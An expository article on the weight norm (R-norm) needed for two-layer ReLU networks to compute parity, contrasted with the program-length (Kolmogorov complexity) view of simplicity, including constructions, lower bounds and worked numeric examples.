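# The weight norm of parity and other functions with very short programs

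## Two measures of a simple function: weight norm and program length

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. A one-line program, `return sum(bits) % 2`, computes it for a string of any length. A neural network with one hidden layer can also compute parity, but its weights have to grow as the string gets longer. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, proved that the minimum total weight size, by a standard measure, grows in proportion to the number of bits.

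Program length and weight norm both measure how simple a function is, and both appear in explanations of why trained networks do well on inputs they have never seen. Most training recipes penalise large weights, and a theory of induction from the 1960s favours the explanation with the shortest program. If small weights meant short programs, the penalty would amount to a search for short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that in one architecture the smallest weight norm matches program length up to a logarithmic factor. The two do not match in a two-layer network, and parity is a small enough example that one can check most of this by hand.

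### Why a learner needs a preference

Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no function of 10 bits and has the correct answer for 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. There are still $2^{24}$ functions, nearly 17 million, that agree with all the data. On any one of the 24 missing inputs, half of those functions give "yes". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version by the same counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They conclude that any learner whose predictions beat chance preferred some functions over others before seeing the data.

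That preference is the learner's inductive bias. It is also commonly called a prior, which strictly means a probability distribution over functions set before any data arrive, and loosely means any ranking of them. Among the functions that fit the data, a norm-based prior ranks highest those that a network can compute with small weights, while a description-length prior ranks highest those with a short program or code.

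### From squared weights to the representation cost

Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, with $-1$ standing for a one. The parity of the bits in a set $S$ is then their product,

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

which is $+1$ when an even number of them are ones. Full parity takes $S$ to be all $d$ bits. A $k$-sparse parity depends on only $k$ of them.

A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,[\,w_j\cdot x+b_j\,]_+ + c ,$$

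where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and $0$ otherwise (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). Each of the $m$ hidden units forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias $b_j$, and passes the result on if it is positive. The output adds up what the units pass on, with outer weights $a_j$. For two bits, $|x_1+x_2|-1$ equals $x_1x_2$ at all four inputs, so a network with two units computes parity:

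$$[x_1+x_2]_+ + [-x_1-x_2]_+ - 1 .$$

Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights. It adds to the training error a multiple of the weight norm, which by default means the sum of the squares of all the weights. The theory mostly leaves the biases out of the sum. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, worked out what this penalty comes to in a two-layer network, and the argument is short. Multiply one unit's $w_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive number $t$ and divide its $a_j$ by $t$. A positive factor passes straight through a ReLU, so the network computes the same function as before. The unit's contribution to half the sum of squares does change, and by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means

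$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{a_j^2}{t^2}+t^2\|w_j\|^2\right)\;\ge\;|a_j|\,\|w_j\| ,$$

with equality when $t^2=|a_j|/\|w_j\|$, the point at which the two layers contribute equally. The best one can do by rescaling is therefore $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. Rescaling does not affect that product, so one may as well give every input weight vector length 1, and the cost is then just $\sum_j|a_j|$, the sum of the absolute outer weights.

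In the two-bit network above, each unit has $a_j=1$ and $\|w_j\|=\sqrt2$. Half the sum of squares is 3, and rebalancing lowers it to $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83.

So a penalty on squares has become a penalty on absolute values, and it now makes sense to attach the cost to the function instead of to a particular set of weights. The representation cost of a function is the smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can compute it. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, calculated it for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width and a single input, counting half the sum of squares:

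$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral measures how much the function bends. The other term is an unwanted contribution from straight lines. The function $f(x)=x$ has no bends, but a network has to build it as $[x]_+-[-x]_+$, which has a weight norm of 2. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to many inputs and removed this contribution by giving the network one linear term whose weights don't count toward the norm.

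The result is the R-norm. For a function $g$ of $d$ inputs, $\|g\|_{\mathcal R}$ is the smallest value of $\sum_j|a_j|$ for which

$$g(x)=\sum_j a_j\,[\,w_j\cdot x+b_j\,]_+ + v\cdot x + c,\qquad \|w_j\|=1,$$

with the vector $v$ and the constant $c$ unpenalised and an integral in place of the sum if the network needs infinitely many units. (The smallest sum of squares is twice the R-norm. The factor makes no difference to how anything grows.) Ongie and colleagues ask for equality on the whole of $d$-dimensional space. Ardeshir and colleagues ask for it only on the ball of radius $\sqrt d$, which is the natural choice for bits, because every string of $d$ values $\pm1$ is a point at distance exactly $\sqrt d$ from the origin. On that ball a unit whose threshold lies outside is either always off or purely linear, and costs nothing.

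The R-norm is defined for functions on the whole ball, but parity is defined only at the $2^d$ points with coordinates $\pm1$, and the network can take any values between them. The R-norm of parity therefore means the smallest R-norm of any function on the ball that equals parity at all of these points. A function with the smallest R-norm among those that fit a given set of examples, whether all $2^d$ points or only some of them, is called a minimum-norm interpolant.

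### Counting bends

The R-norm is hard to calculate for most functions of many inputs, but it is easy for a ridge function, which depends on $x$ only through a single weighted sum. Such a function has the form $g(x)=\phi(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ has length 1. Its R-norm is the total change in the slope of $\phi$, with increases and decreases both counted as positive.

To see why with one input, consider how the slope of a unit with outer weight $a_j$ changes from left to right. At the threshold, it goes from $0$ to $a_j$ if the unit faces right and from $-a_j$ to $0$ if it faces left, a change of $a_j$ in both cases. At each kink of $\phi$, the outer weights of the units with that threshold must therefore add up to the jump in slope, so $\sum_j|a_j|$ must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the jumps. One unit per kink achieves this total, and the free linear term corrects any remaining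 difference in slope. The theorem that Ardeshir and colleagues use extends the formula to ridge functions of $d$ inputs, so adding units that point in other directions cannot give the same ridge function a smaller weight norm.

The building block of their parity networks is a single triangular bump. For a string $w$ of $d$ values $\pm1$, the sum $w\cdot x$ is the number of places where $x$ agrees with $w$ minus the number where it disagrees. The bump equals 1 where $w\cdot x=0$, falls linearly to 0 at $w\cdot x=\pm1$, and stays at 0 beyond. If $d$ is even, $w\cdot x$ is always even, so the bump is 1 on the inputs that agree with $w$ in exactly half their places and 0 on every other input.

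The vector $w$ has length $\sqrt d$, so the formula needs the normalised sum $z=w\cdot x/\sqrt d$. In terms of $z$ the bump runs from $-1/\sqrt d$ to $1/\sqrt d$. It climbs with slope $\sqrt d$ and comes down with slope $-\sqrt d$. The slope changes by $\sqrt d$ at the left foot, by $2\sqrt d$ at the peak and by $\sqrt d$ at the right foot, which gives

$$\|\text{bump}\|_{\mathcal R}=4\sqrt d .$$

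The network $[w\cdot x+1]_+-2[w\cdot x]_++[w\cdot x-1]_+$ has outer weights with absolute values 1, 2 and 1, and each input weight vector has length $\sqrt d$, so the products again sum to $4\sqrt d$. The sum is 40 for 100 bits and 400 for 10,000 bits.

The growth occurs because flipping one bit moves the input by a distance of 2, whatever $d$ is, but moves the normalised sum by only $2/\sqrt d$. If a function of that sum has to change its value when a single bit flips, its slope must be of order $\sqrt d$ somewhere. A program can instead count agreements and compare the count with $d/2$, which doesn't require a steep slope.

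### Program length and its additive constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a short loop can print. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because fewer than $2^m$ strings can have a description shorter than $m$ bits. For a yes-or-no function of $d$ bits, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the program is given $d$, this length is the same, up to a constant, as that of the shortest program that prints the table of all $2^d$ answers, because a program can print the table by computing the function on every input, or compute the function by looking up the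 answer in the table.

Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for an object gives a LISP program for the same object. The LISP program is longer by the size of the interpreter, which does not depend on the object. The constant need not be small. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically a definite number.

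The program for the parity of 20 bits is far shorter than the constant by which $K$ can differ between universal machines. Someone could build a universal machine with a special one-bit instruction for parity, or for any other function of 20 bits. A statement about $K$ for one small function is therefore close to meaningless. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic", and the remedy is to take a family of functions, one for each $d$, and ask how $K$ grows with $d$. Changing the machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant, which cannot affect whether $K$ stays bounded or grows without limit.

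Ebtekar and colleagues take the objection further than most advocates of short programs do. They point out that any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives likely objects short codewords, so "simple" can stand for any preference until someone chooses the language. They propose choosing it based on what the learner already has access to, including the software and data on its machine.

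Representation cost is an exact number with no unspecified additive constant, so the bump's is exactly $4\sqrt d$ for every $d$. But it depends on the architecture much as $K$ depends on the language, and unlike with $K$, no constant bounds the difference. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) shows this for networks without ReLUs, which can compute only linear functions. In a fully connected network with two layers, the cost of a linear function with coefficients $\beta$ is twice the Euclidean length of $\beta$. In a "diagonal" network, whose first layer just multiplies each input by its own weight, the cost is twice the sum of the absolute coefficients. So $\beta=(3,3)$ has a lower cost than $\beta=(5,0)$ in the fully connected network, about 8.5 against 10, but a higher cost in the diagonal network, 12 against 10. With $n$ inputs the two costs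 can differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so a claim that a function "has a small norm" is incomplete without the architecture.

### The program length of a parity

For full parity, $K$ is a constant if the program is given $d$, because it only has to multiply all the inputs together. A program that has to store $d$ itself needs about $\log_2 d$ more bits. A $k$-sparse parity needs a longer program, because the program has to contain the set $S$. There are $\binom dk$ sets of size $k$, so if $d$ and $k$ are given, the program can store the position of $S$ in a standard ordering of these sets. This takes about $\log_2\binom dk$ bits, plus a constant.

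For most sets, no program can be much shorter than this. Different sets give different functions, so the counting argument for coin tosses applies again, and fewer than one set in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than $\log_2\binom dk$. The exceptions are sets with a pattern, such as the first $k$ bits or every third bit.

On 100 input bits, a typical 3-sparse parity takes about 17 bits to specify, a typical 10-sparse one about 44, and a typical 50-sparse one about 96. The number then falls, because choosing three inputs to leave out takes as many bits as choosing three to include, and at $k=100$ there is only one parity. No parity on $d$ inputs needs much more than $d$ bits, whereas a typical function on $d$ inputs needs about $2^d$.

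### Two priors over functions

Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a probability in 1964. If a universal machine is given coin flips as its program, the flips begin with a particular $n$-bit program with probability $2^{-n}$. Each function therefore has probability at least $2^{-K(f)}$, and authors often take the prior to be proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, as Musat does. On 100 bits, this makes full parity about $2^{96}$ times more probable than a typical 50-sparse parity, up to a constant factor that depends on the choice of machine.

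The two priors lead to learning rules of the same shape. With $L(f)$ for the error of $f$ on the data and $\lambda$ for the strength of the weight decay, they minimise

$$L(f)+\lambda\,\|f\|_{\mathcal R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid f)+K(f).$$

The expression on the right is a two-part code length, the bits needed to state the function plus the bits needed to state the data given the function. Among functions that fit every example perfectly, the error terms are equal, so the choice depends only on the R-norm or $K$. In practice, no one applies either rule exactly, because no algorithm computes $K$ and gradient descent with weight decay need not reach the smallest norm.

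The term "prior" is also used for the probability distribution over functions that results from drawing a network's weights at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies this distribution. A function's probability depends on how much of the space of weights computes it, while its representation cost depends only on the point with the smallest norm among those that compute it. A function could therefore have a low representation cost but also a low probability, or a high cost and a high probability.

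### Units, weights and bits

The number of hidden units in a network, the size of its weights, and the number of bits needed to write the weights down can vary independently, but people often conflate them when they discuss "simple networks."

Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing width on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks with 32 units already fitted the training images perfectly, but adding more units kept reducing the error on new images, even with no explicit penalty on the weights. On the textbook view, the extra units should have led to overfitting. Evidently the limit on the number of units was not what prevented overfitting in these networks, and the researchers suggested that some implicit control on the norm of the weights might be.

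It is easy to construct networks in which either the number of units or the weight norm is large and the other is small. Replacing one unit of outer weight 1 with a thousand copies of outer weight $1/1000$ changes neither the function nor $\sum_j|a_j|$. The curve $x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ needs infinitely many units because it bends everywhere, yet its total change of slope is only 4. A single unit, meanwhile, can have an outer weight of a million. For full parity, the ridge network that Ardeshir and colleagues describe has about $d$ units, while their exact interpolant has a smaller norm but more than $2^d$ units.

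A bound on the weight norm does not by itself limit the number of bits needed to write the weights down, because a real number can hold any amount of information. One weight between 0 and 1 can encode a whole library in its binary digits. A large weight can also have a short description, as $2^{1000}$ does, which takes six characters to write. Musat therefore limits the precision as well, by restricting the weights to multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. Every non-zero weight then adds at least $\delta^2$ to the sum of squares, so the norm caps the number of non-zero weights. If there are at most $N$ of them, recording the position of each takes about $\log_2N$ bits, or roughly 10,000 bits in all for $N=1{,}000$. Splitting one unit into a thousand copies with tiny weights no longer works either, because no non-zero weight can be smaller in size than $\delta$.

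Even at fixed precision, listing the weights one by one can take far more bits than the shortest program that prints them. The triangular bump has three units and $3d$ input weights, all $\pm1$ if left unnormalised. When $w$ is the string of all ones, a few lines of code print the entire network for any $d$. Adding a routine that runs the network gives a program for the function, so $K$ stays constant while the R-norm of the bump rises as $4\sqrt d$. The repetition in the weights makes the program short but doesn't lower the norm, because each of the $3d$ weights enters the sum of squares separately.

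## Full parity in a two-layer ReLU network

The one-line program for parity counts the ones, and a two-layer ReLU network can do the same, because the count is a weighted sum of the inputs. Ardeshir and colleagues worked out this network's R-norm and proved that no other ridge function has an R-norm smaller by more than a constant factor. They then found a network that has a much smaller R-norm and does not count the ones.

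### Counting the ones with a sawtooth

Let $s=x_1+\dots+x_d$. Since $-1$ stands for a one, $s$ is $d$ minus twice the number of ones. It takes the values $d, d-2,\dots,-d$, and parity changes sign from each value to the next. A function of $s$ that equals parity has to alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ at these $d+1$ evenly spaced points, and the simplest such function joins the points with straight lines. This is the sawtooth. For four bits it is

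$$-s-3+2[s+2]_+-2[s]_++2[s-2]_+ ,$$

which equals $1,-1,1,-1,1$ at $s=-4,-2,0,2,4$. The part $-s-3$ is the free linear term. Each of the three units has input weights $(1,1,1,1)$, a vector of length 2, and an outer weight of size 2, so it contributes 4 to the R-norm. The total is 12.

For $d$ bits, the ridge formula needs the normalised sum $z=s/\sqrt d$. Neighbouring points are $2/\sqrt d$ apart in $z$ and the value changes by 2 between them, so the slope alternates between $\sqrt d$ and $-\sqrt d$. The $d$ line segments meet at $d-1$ kinks, and the slope changes by $2\sqrt d$ at each:

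$$\|\text{sawtooth}\|_{\mathcal R}=2(d-1)\sqrt d .$$

The weight norm is 120 for 16 bits and 1,980 for 100 bits, with one hidden unit per kink. It grows as $d^{3/2}$ because the number of kinks contributes a factor of $d$ and their steepness contributes a factor of $\sqrt d$.

### No other ridge function is cheaper

The sawtooth gives every bit the same weight, but a ridge function could use unequal weights. With weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, the 16 strings of four bits all have different sums. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that unequal weights can't lower the R-norm much, because any ridge function that is within $1/2$ of parity at every input has an R-norm of at least $d^{3/2}/(2\sqrt2)$.

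To see why, take a ridge function $\phi(u\cdot x)$ with $u$ of length 1. None of the weights $u_i$ can be zero, because flipping bit $i$ would then reverse the parity without changing $u\cdot x$. Start from the input where every bit has the opposite sign to its weight, and flip the bits one at a time until they all match. This path visits $d+1$ inputs. Flipping bit $i$ raises $u\cdot x$ by $2|u_i|$ and reverses the parity, so $\phi$ must go from at least $1/2$ to at most $-1/2$, or the other way. Somewhere between the two values of $u\cdot x$, the slope of $\phi$ therefore has size at least $1/(2|u_i|)$, and the sign of this slope alternates from one flip to the next.

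Going from a slope of $m$ to a slope of $-m'$ is a change of $m+m'$. The total change of slope along the path is therefore at least the sum of all the $1/(2|u_i|)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{2|u_i|}\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{\sum_i 2|u_i|}\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{2\sqrt d}=\frac{d^{3/2}}2 .$$

The last inequality holds because the absolute entries of a vector of length 1 add up to at most $\sqrt d$. (The published constant is slightly smaller.)

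In the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the $d$ gaps share a limited total width, so widening one narrows others, and the function must be steeper in those. With 16 bits and weights proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, the smallest weight is about $1/37{,}800$ after the weight vector is scaled to length 1. An exact fit then needs a slope of about 37,800 in the corresponding gap, compared with 4 in the sawtooth.

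A small refinement shows that the sawtooth is the cheapest of all ridge functions that fit parity exactly. With an exact fit the value changes by 2 in each gap, so the slopes are at least $1/|u_i|$. Every slope also counts twice in the total, once for the change before it and once for the change after it, except those at the two ends of the path. The bits can be flipped in any order, so one can average the bound over all orders. Each slope then counts $2-2/d$ times, and the total is at least

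$$\frac{2(d-1)}d\sum_i\frac1{|u_i|}\;\ge\;\frac{2(d-1)}d\,d^{3/2}=2(d-1)\sqrt d ,$$

exactly the cost of the sawtooth.

### One bump in every direction

A network has to use more than one weighted sum to get below $d^{3/2}$. Ardeshir and colleagues' construction uses all $2^d$ sign vectors $w$ and puts one triangular bump on each. It is simplest when $d$ is even, though the result also holds for odd $d$.

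Recall that the bump for $w$ is 1 on the inputs with $w\cdot x=0$, is 0 on all other inputs, and costs $4\sqrt d$. An input with $w\cdot x=0$ differs from $w$ in exactly $d/2$ places, so its parity is $(-1)^{d/2}\chi(w)$, where $\chi$ is full parity. All the inputs on which the bump is 1 thus have the same parity. Multiplied by that sign, the bump fits parity on those inputs and contributes nothing elsewhere. They make up a fraction

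$$q=\binom d{d/2}\Big/2^d\;\approx\;\frac{0.8}{\sqrt d}$$

of the total. For 16 bits this is 12,870 inputs out of 65,536, or just under a fifth.

Now average the signed bumps over all $w$. For any given input $x$, a fraction $q$ of the sign vectors have $w\cdot x=0$. Each of their bumps contributes $\chi(x)$ and every other bump contributes 0, so the average is $q\,\chi(x)$. Dividing by $q$ gives parity at every input:

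$$g(x)=\frac1{q\,2^d}\sum_{w\in\{\pm1\}^d}(-1)^{d/2}\chi(w)\,\text{bump}(w\cdot x).$$

An average of functions with R-norm $4\sqrt d$ has R-norm at most $4\sqrt d$, so the R-norm of $g$ is at most $4\sqrt d/q$, or about $5d$. A lemma in the same paper implies that $g$ attains this bound, so one cannot write the same function with smaller outer weights.

With 8 bits, the sawtooth has a slightly smaller weight norm than the average, 39.6 against 41.4. At 10 bits the average becomes smaller, at 51.4 against 56.9, and its relative advantage then grows as $\sqrt d$. With 16 bits, the average has a norm of about 81, against 120 for the sawtooth.

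The sawtooth has a larger norm than the average because each of its kinks adds $2\sqrt d$ to the norm, however few inputs lie there. With 16 bits, 12,870 inputs have eight ones and only 16 have exactly one, but the kinks at these two counts add the same amount. In the average, every bump is at the value of its own weighted sum that the most inputs share. The string of all zeros is at the far end of the count of ones, but it lies in the middle of the weighted sum for 12,870 other sign vectors.

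The drawback is the number of units. Because $w$ and $-w$ give the same bump, the network has $2^{d-1}$ bumps of three units each. For 16 bits, that is 98,304 units, compared with 15 for the sawtooth.

### Far fewer units with a small error

Most of those units are unnecessary if small errors are allowed. Ardeshir and colleagues drew $k$ sign vectors at random and averaged only their bumps. At a given input, about $kq$ of the $k$ bumps are expected to be non-zero. Dividing the sum by $kq$ gives parity multiplied by the ratio of the actual number of non-zero bumps to the expected number, so the error is the relative deviation of that number from its expectation.

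The probability that this deviation exceeds $\epsilon$ falls exponentially with $kq\epsilon^2$. If it is below $2^{-d}$ for each input, some choice of the $k$ vectors keeps the deviation within $\epsilon$ for all $2^d$ inputs at once. This condition requires $kq\epsilon^2$ to be of order $d$, and since $q$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, $k$ is of order $d^{3/2}/\epsilon^2$. The bound of $4\sqrt d/q$ on the R-norm does not depend on $k$, so the R-norm remains of order $d$.

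For 100 bits, an error of at most $1/2$ keeps the sign of the output correct on every input. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average deviates from its mean, shows that fewer than 8,000 sign vectors are enough to achieve this. They require fewer than 24,000 units, whereas the exact average has $2^{99}$ bumps.

The full theorem covers a range of networks between the average of bumps and the sawtooth. It replaces each bump with a partial sawtooth, which fits parity wherever $|w\cdot x|\le t$ and is 0 on the other inputs. Setting $t=0$ gives the bump, and $t=d$ gives the complete sawtooth. For a fixed error, once $t$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt d$, the network needs about $d^2/t$ units and has an R-norm of about $t\sqrt d$, ignoring constants, so the product of the two stays at $d^{5/2}$. When $t=d$, there are about $d$ units and the R-norm is of order $d^{3/2}$.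 When $t$ is of order $\sqrt d$, there are about $d^{3/2}$ units and the R-norm is of order $d$. Weight decay favours a small $t$, even though this takes more units, because it penalises only the norm.

### Counting in larger cycles

For a whole number $r$, the function $\cos(\pi s/2r)$ repeats whenever $2r$ more bits are set, and for $r=1$ it is parity up to a sign. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that for even $d$ and $r$ up to $\sqrt d/4$, every ridge function within $1/2$ of this cosine has an R-norm of order at least $d^{3/2}/r^2$. Averaging ridge functions over many directions approximates the cosine to any fixed accuracy with an R-norm of order $d/r$, apart from logarithmic factors.

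Averaging also helps with functions other than parity, provided they oscillate fast. The benefit shrinks in proportion to $r$ and is gone by the time the function takes about $\sqrt d$ bits to repeat. A slower cosine needs a longer program than parity because the program has to store $r$, which takes about $\log_2 r$ extra bits for a typical $r$. Yet it needs a smaller weight norm than parity once $r$ outgrows the logarithmic factors.

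### From a small correlation to a large norm

No arrangement of units can bring parity's weight norm down to $\sqrt d$ or to a constant. The proof uses the fact that every ReLU unit has only a small correlation with parity. The correlation of a function $h$ with parity is the average of $h(x)\chi(x)$ over all $2^d$ inputs. Parity has a correlation of 1 with itself. Constants and single bits have a correlation of 0 with it if $d$ is at least 2, so the free linear term contributes nothing.

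Suppose that no unit with an input weight vector of length 1 has a correlation with parity larger than $c$ in size. If a network with outer weights $a_j$ equals parity at every input, its own correlation with parity is 1. That correlation is also the sum of the units' correlations, each multiplied by its outer weight, so

$$1\;\le\;c\sum_j|a_j| ,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_j|a_j|\;\ge\;\frac1c .$$

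If each hidden unit contributes little to parity relative to its outer weight, the outer weights must be large in total, however many units there are. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2015), in *Model complexities of shallow networks representing highly varying functions*, give the rule for hidden units of any kind that a function nearly orthogonal to every available unit has a large norm.

For ReLU units, Ardeshir and colleagues showed that $c$ is at most $8/d$ when $d\ge8$. Their proof groups the inputs into squares, each consisting of an input $x$, the two inputs obtained by flipping bit $i$ or bit $j$, and the one obtained by flipping both. Parity has the signs $+,-,-,+$ on these four points, or the reverse. If a unit is linear across the square, its four values cancel when added with those signs, so only squares that the unit's threshold cuts through can contribute. Such a square contributes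 at most $4|w_i|$, because flipping bit $i$ changes the unit's output by at most $2|w_i|$.

The total is small for two reasons. First, a vector of length 1 with $d$ entries has typical entries of about $1/\sqrt d$, so each cut square contributes little. Second, few squares are cut. A unit's threshold is a hyperplane, and Patrick O'Neil proved in the 1970s that a hyperplane can cut at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the cube's edges, the pairs of inputs that differ in one bit (recounted in Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021), *Slicing the hypercube is not easy*). For even $d$, the exact bound, quoted in Klein (2022), *Slicing all Edges of an n-cube Requires n^{2/3} Hyperplanes*, equals the fraction $q$ from the averaging construction. Multiplying the two factors of $1/\sqrt d$ gives a correlation of order $1/d$.

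The constant 8 requires choosing bits $i$ and $j$ that have neither large weights nor unusually many cut edges. At most half the bits have more than twice the average number of cut edges allowed by O'Neil's bound, and at most a quarter have a weight above $2/\sqrt d$. That leaves at least a quarter of the bits to choose from, which is at least two when $d\ge8$.

With $c=8/d$, every two-layer ReLU network that computes full parity has an R-norm of at least $d/8$. A network whose root-mean-square error is at most $1-\alpha$ still has an R-norm of at least $\alpha d/8$, so allowing an error of $1/2$ only halves the bound. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has an error of 1 and an R-norm of 0.

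The representation cost of full parity is therefore of order $d$. It grows without limit, though only polynomially, while the program stays one line long. Ardeshir and colleagues checked that the orders of growth are the same under a variant of the norm that also penalizes linear functions. The orders are also the same for the parity of any fixed fraction of the bits.

Counting hyperplanes instead of weights leads to a harder problem. A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some value and 0 otherwise. If a circuit of these units computes parity, the hyperplanes of its first layer must together cut every edge of the cube. O'Neil's bound implies that cutting every edge takes at least about $\sqrt d$ hyperplanes. Yehuda and Yehudayoff made the first improvement in fifty years, to $d^{0.51}$, and Klein raised the bound to $d^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The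 best known construction uses about $5d/6$ hyperplanes.

### The exact cost for an even number of bits

For 16 bits, the published bounds place the R-norm between 2 and 81. Both bounds grow linearly in $d$, with constants $1/8$ and about 5, so they differ by a factor of about 40 however large $d$ becomes. For even $d$, a more careful calculation shows that the norm is about $2.5d$.

Widening the bumps lowers the upper bound. Since $w\cdot x$ is always even, a bump can come down to 0 at $\pm2$ instead of $\pm1$, which halves its slopes and its weight norm. The average then has a weight norm of about $2.5d$, which is smaller than the sawtooth's for four or more bits.

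A single fold, $|w\cdot x|$, is slightly better still. Consider the average of $\chi(w)\,|w\cdot x|$ over all $w$. Flipping a bit of $x$ has the same effect on $w\cdot x$ as flipping that bit of $w$, which reverses the sign of $\chi(w)$. The average therefore changes sign whenever any one bit of $x$ flips, and the only functions on the cube that do so are multiples of parity. Each fold costs $2\sqrt d$. Dividing by the size of the average gives a network for parity with cost

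$$\frac{2^{d-1}\sqrt d}{\binom{d-2}{d/2-1}} .$$

For four bits this is 8. A constant can take over the work of half the folds without changing the cost, which leaves a formula that one can check by hand:

$$\chi(x)=3-\tfrac12\big(|x_1{+}x_2{+}x_3{+}x_4|+|x_1{+}x_2{-}x_3{-}x_4|+|x_1{-}x_2{+}x_3{-}x_4|+|x_1{-}x_2{-}x_3{+}x_4|\big).$$

If the number of ones is even, one of the four absolute values is 4 and the others are 0. If it is odd, all four are 2. Each of the halved folds adds 2 to the weight norm, and the total of 8 is two thirds of the sawtooth's.

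No network is cheaper, because no ReLU unit correlates with parity more strongly than the units in these folds do. A unit's output is half of $w\cdot x+b$ plus half of its absolute value, and the linear half has no correlation with parity, so only $|w\cdot x+b|$ matters. One can write an absolute value as an integral of cosines,

$$|y|=\frac1\pi\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1-\cos ty}{t^2}\,dt ,$$

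and for even $d$ the correlation of parity with $\cos(t(w\cdot x+b))$ is $\pm\cos(tb)\prod_i\sin(tw_i)$, because the bits are independent. The correlation of parity with $|w\cdot x+b|$ is then at most

$$\frac1\pi\int\prod_i|\sin(tw_i)|\,\frac{dt}{t^2}\;\le\;\Big(\prod_i|w_i|\Big)^{1/d}\,\frac1\pi\int|\sin t|^d\,\frac{dt}{t^2}$$

in size, by Hölder's inequality. The first factor on the right is the geometric mean of the weights. For a vector of length 1 it is at most $1/\sqrt d$, and it reaches that value only when all the weights have the same size. A unit with equal-sized weights and $b=0$ turns both inequalities into equalities. These are the units in the folds, and they all contribute to parity with the right sign, so the correlation rule gives a lower bound equal to the cost of the network.

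| Bits | Sawtooth | Average of narrow bumps | Smallest possible R-norm | Lower bound $d/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 18.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 56.9 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 120 | 81.5 | 38.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,980 | 503 | 249 | 12.5 |

By the same argument, every unit in a minimum-norm interpolant of the complete parity table must have input weights of equal size and a threshold at zero, since any other unit would waste some of its outer weight. Solving for the outer weights then shows that at least $2^{d-2}$ such units are necessary, which is 4 for four bits and 16,384 for sixteen. An exact fit at the smallest norm therefore needs exponentially many units, although a polynomial number is enough for a close approximation at a similar norm.

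### Other kinds of hidden unit

The order of growth depends on the hidden units' activation function. Kůrková and Sanguineti consider threshold units, about $d$ of which can count the ones in the input, with outer weights whose absolute values add up to about $2d$. The sawtooth's steep slopes add a factor of $\sqrt d$, which threshold units avoid because they jump from 0 to 1 however small their input weights are.

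With threshold units, too, using many directions requires a smaller weight norm than using one. The difference of two threshold units picks out the inputs with $w\cdot x=0$, so the averaging construction has a weight norm of $2/q$, or about $2.5\sqrt d$. For 100 bits, this is about 25, compared with about 200 for the counting construction. The advantage of averaging therefore does not come from the shape of the ReLU.

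The outcome is very different with Gaussian units, which respond to the distance between the input and a fixed centre. Kůrková and Sanguineti place the centres at the corners of the cube. They proved that parity's norm then exceeds $2^{d/2}$ for Gaussians of any width, although parity has the same one-line program in all three cases.

### Many directions instead of one count

Researchers had often credited norms of this kind with favouring low-dimensional structure, meaning functions that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Ardeshir and colleagues point out that for parity the R-norm favours a function that varies in many directions, even though a function of one weighted sum fits parity exactly. This bias becomes stronger as $d$ grows. For 100 bits, the network that counts the ones has eight times the R-norm of the network with the smallest R-norm.

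A programmer would be unlikely to write the lower-norm network. It compares the input with an enormous number of reference strings, checks whether more than half the bits agree with each one, and adds up the results with signs that depend on the parity of the reference string. Its description is still short, because a program can loop over all the strings $w$ and compute each sign. A description-length prior would favour the counting network by the few extra symbols that the loop takes, whereas the norm-based prior favours the lower-norm network by a margin that grows with $d$.

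Both networks compute parity on every string of bits, but they differ between the corners of the cube, and the R-norm depends on their values there too. With four bits, for example, the sawtooth equals 1 and the network of four folds equals 3 at the point where all the inputs are 0.

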